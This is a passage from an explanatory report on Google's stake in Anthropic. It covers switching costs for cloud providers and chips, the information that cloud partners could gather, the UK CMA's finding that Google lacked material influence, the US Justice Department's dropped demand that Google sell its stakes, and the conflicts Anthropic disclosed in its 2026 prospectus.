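Their criticism applies to the section containing the staff's discussion of switching costs (the money, time and engineering needed to move to another provider or chip), much of which concerns what could happen. It has less bearing on the evidence that cloud companies received confidential information, which appears mostly in an earlier section that describes contracts and internal documents.

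### Whether Anthropic could leave Google

A developer can move to another cloud only if that cloud has servers available. In 2023 one developer told reporters that it was "literally not possible" to get AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance. That year, one of the cloud companies wrote internally that it was turning away a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods and could not sign long contracts. Another internal document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the scarce GPUs, and that this encouraged hoarding.

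Anthropic's large contracts tied it to its suppliers, but they also secured capacity that smaller developers could not get. The FTC staff thought a cloud company might limit other developers' access to favour the one it partly owned.

A spending commitment makes it expensive to leave a cloud provider. Suppose a developer has promised its provider $100 million a year, and a competitor offers the same computing for $70 million. If the developer moves all its work, it pays the competitor $70 million and still owes the first provider $100 million. The cheaper offer saves money only on work beyond the minimum. The staff also suggested that a developer might accept a longer commitment than it wanted because it came with investment and scarce machines, or stay with a provider in the hope of further investment. Some clouds also charge customers to move data out, which adds to the cost of leaving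 for a developer with a lot of training data.

Rapid growth can make a commitment less restrictive, because a company can meet an old minimum while sending new work elsewhere. Anthropic's computing needs have grown quickly, but it has also made much larger commitments since 2023, including the $121.3 billion minimum with Google.

Changing chips takes engineering work as well as money. Developers run their models through software written for a particular type of chip, such as CUDA for Nvidia's chips or Neuron for Amazon's. A developer switching from Google's TPUs to Nvidia's GPUs has to rewrite the parts of its code that deal directly with the chip. As long as Google offered TPUs only through its cloud, a developer that left the cloud also had to stop using TPUs.

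OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud gives some idea of how long changing cloud providers can take. The companies announced in July 2019 that OpenAI would transfer its services to Azure. FTC staff found a change in OpenAI's public code labeled "move to azure" from December 2020, 17 months later. This suggests that the work was not finished quickly, though one change to public code does not show that the main systems took that long to move.

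Anthropic has probably already done much of the technical work needed to switch suppliers, because it uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Maintaining software for several kinds of chip takes extra work, but it makes shifting jobs between suppliers easier. The CMA concluded that Anthropic seemed to have arranged its supply to avoid depending on a single company. It also pointed out that Anthropic sold its models through several channels and had a range of investors.

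The CMA obtained the percentages of computing that Anthropic bought from Google and Amazon in 2023 but removed them from the published decision, so the public cannot check how balanced this supply was. Amazon became Anthropic's primary cloud provider only in September, so Anthropic may have relied on Google much more heavily in the months after the February announcement than over the year as a whole.

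Anthropic has several computing suppliers, but one may not be able to replace another easily. Its April 2026 agreements with Google and Amazon were each so large that no competitor is likely to have that much computing capacity idle. Anthropic is also planning its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). These would reduce its dependence on rented buildings and servers, but it would still need chips from Google, Nvidia or another designer.

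### What Google could learn about Anthropic

A cloud provider learns a good deal about any large customer, such as how much computing it uses and when it needs more. The partnerships gave some cloud companies much more information. The FTC staff found that at least one could see how many customers its partner had and how the partner's revenue changed from week to week. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One company in the study called such financial information "very sensitive".

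Cloud companies also valued the technical knowledge they gained from their partnerships. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need, which could help it decide where to build data centres and how to design chips. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Another document discussed the risk that cloud companies would clone their partners' research.

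Information of this kind would clearly be useful to Google, because its Gemini models compete with Claude. But the published report doesn't show which of these practices, if any, occurred at Google. One cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, and this sounds more like Amazon or Microsoft than Google, which had been developing leading models for years. The other findings could apply to any of the three.

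About a week after the FTC opened its inquiry, The Information's *Anthropic's Antitrust Advantage* reported that Google and Amazon did not receive Anthropic's model weights, citing two people familiar with the agreement. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model or build on it. Microsoft, by contrast, had access to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4, according to another source. If these accounts are right, Google could not simply copy Claude, though withholding the weights would not hide Anthropic's sales, prices or plans.

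Selling Claude through the cloud companies has since given them another source of information. Lichtenberg reports that sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud marketplaces rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's prospectus says this gives the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" on their platforms. Google can therefore see some of what business customers pay for Claude while it tries to sell them Gemini. Relying on these marketplaces also makes Anthropic dependent on the cloud companies for customers, which was hardly a problem when Google first invested.

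### Whether Google could steer Anthropic's decisions

The CMA conducted the most thorough public examination of Google's influence. It can review a deal as a merger only if the deal brings two businesses under common ownership or control and passes a test based on UK turnover or share of supply. The lowest level of control that counts is material influence, which a company has if it can materially affect another's commercial policy, including the other company's strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve its goals. A company can have material influence without holding any votes.

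The CMA first examined Google's stake, which carried no votes or board seat. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial interest in the company, elects some of its directors, so a trustee with ties to Google could have given Google indirect influence over the board. Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had ever worked at Google.

Google's consultation rights were harder to dismiss. The CMA accepted that such rights can in principle help an investor influence a company. But other investors also held them, and might want different things from Google. The CMA also considered whether Anthropic might give Google's advice extra weight because of Google's expertise in AI. It noted that Amazon had considerable expertise too, and found no sign in the companies' internal documents that Anthropic was deferring to Google.

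The CMA then considered whether Anthropic depended on Google for computing, sales or funding. In an earlier case on Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral, it had said that a computing contract could give a supplier material influence over a developer that became dependent enough. A lender can gain influence similarly, for example by threatening to withdraw its loans. Anthropic had alternatives in all three areas, and none of its agreements required Google's consent for a particular course of action. The internal documents showed frequent contact between the companies, but most of it was technical and concerned carrying out the computing and distribution agreements.

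On 19 November 2024 the CMA therefore decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's UK turnover was also below the £70 million threshold. Without material influence the CMA had no jurisdiction, so it did not need to settle the share-of-supply test and never decided whether the partnership harmed competition.

The internal documents are the strongest evidence that Google was not directing Anthropic, because they show how the companies behaved as well as what their contracts allowed. They are less useful for detecting whether Anthropic restrained itself. The CMA recognises in its guidance that a company may avoid a strategy because it expects a conflict with a powerful investor. Anthropic told the CMA that it did not set its strategy around its investors' business interests, but if its managers had dropped an idea because Google would dislike it, they might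 have left no written record.

The CMA limited its conclusion to the partnership "in its current form". Google has since invested far more and signed much larger computing contracts, so Anthropic may depend on Google more than it did in 2024. Google's formal power over Anthropic is still very limited. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, and a company formed by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, enough to outvote Google and all other investors combined.

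### The US Justice Department's proposal

On 20 November 2024, the day after the CMA's decision, the US Justice Department asked a court for remedies that would have forced Google to sell its stakes in AI companies whose products might compete with search, including Anthropic. The department had won a case that August over Google's illegal monopoly in internet search. It was concerned that Google could use such investments to protect its position in search.

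Anthropic opposed the proposal, arguing that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, saying that a ban on AI investments could have unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of future AI investments. Judge Amit Mehta's remedies decision that September did not require Google to sell its stake. The decision was about restoring competition in search, so it does not show that Anthropic was independent of Google.

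### The warnings of 2026

Anthropic described the conflict of interest in its prospectus when it went public. In a passage Lichtenberg quotes, it wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It called the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It warned that these companies might put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's, or favour other customers, including competitors they had invested in. It also warned that they might use what they learned about Anthropic to compete with it.

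These warnings show that Anthropic considers the risks serious enough to tell investors about, but not that Google has mistreated it. Companies going public list many things that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The same warning in the prospectus applies to all three large suppliers, which suggests that having several does not remove the problem.

Khan, by then no longer at the FTC, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about. Such a conflict can exist even if Google has no influence over Anthropic, because owning the shares changes Google's own incentives. Suppose Gemini wins a contract that would have earned Anthropic $100 million in profit. Google's 13.4% stake would have given it a claim on $13.4 million of that, so winning the contract is worth less to Google than if it owned no shares. Google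 may also lose the sale of the computing Anthropic would have used for the work. These losses give Google a reason to compete less aggressively, but also a reason not to damage Anthropic.

By December, some critics were more concerned about how trouble at AI companies would affect everyone else. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) links Anthropic's ties to large technology companies with risks to workers and retirement savings, including the savings of people who own no AI shares.
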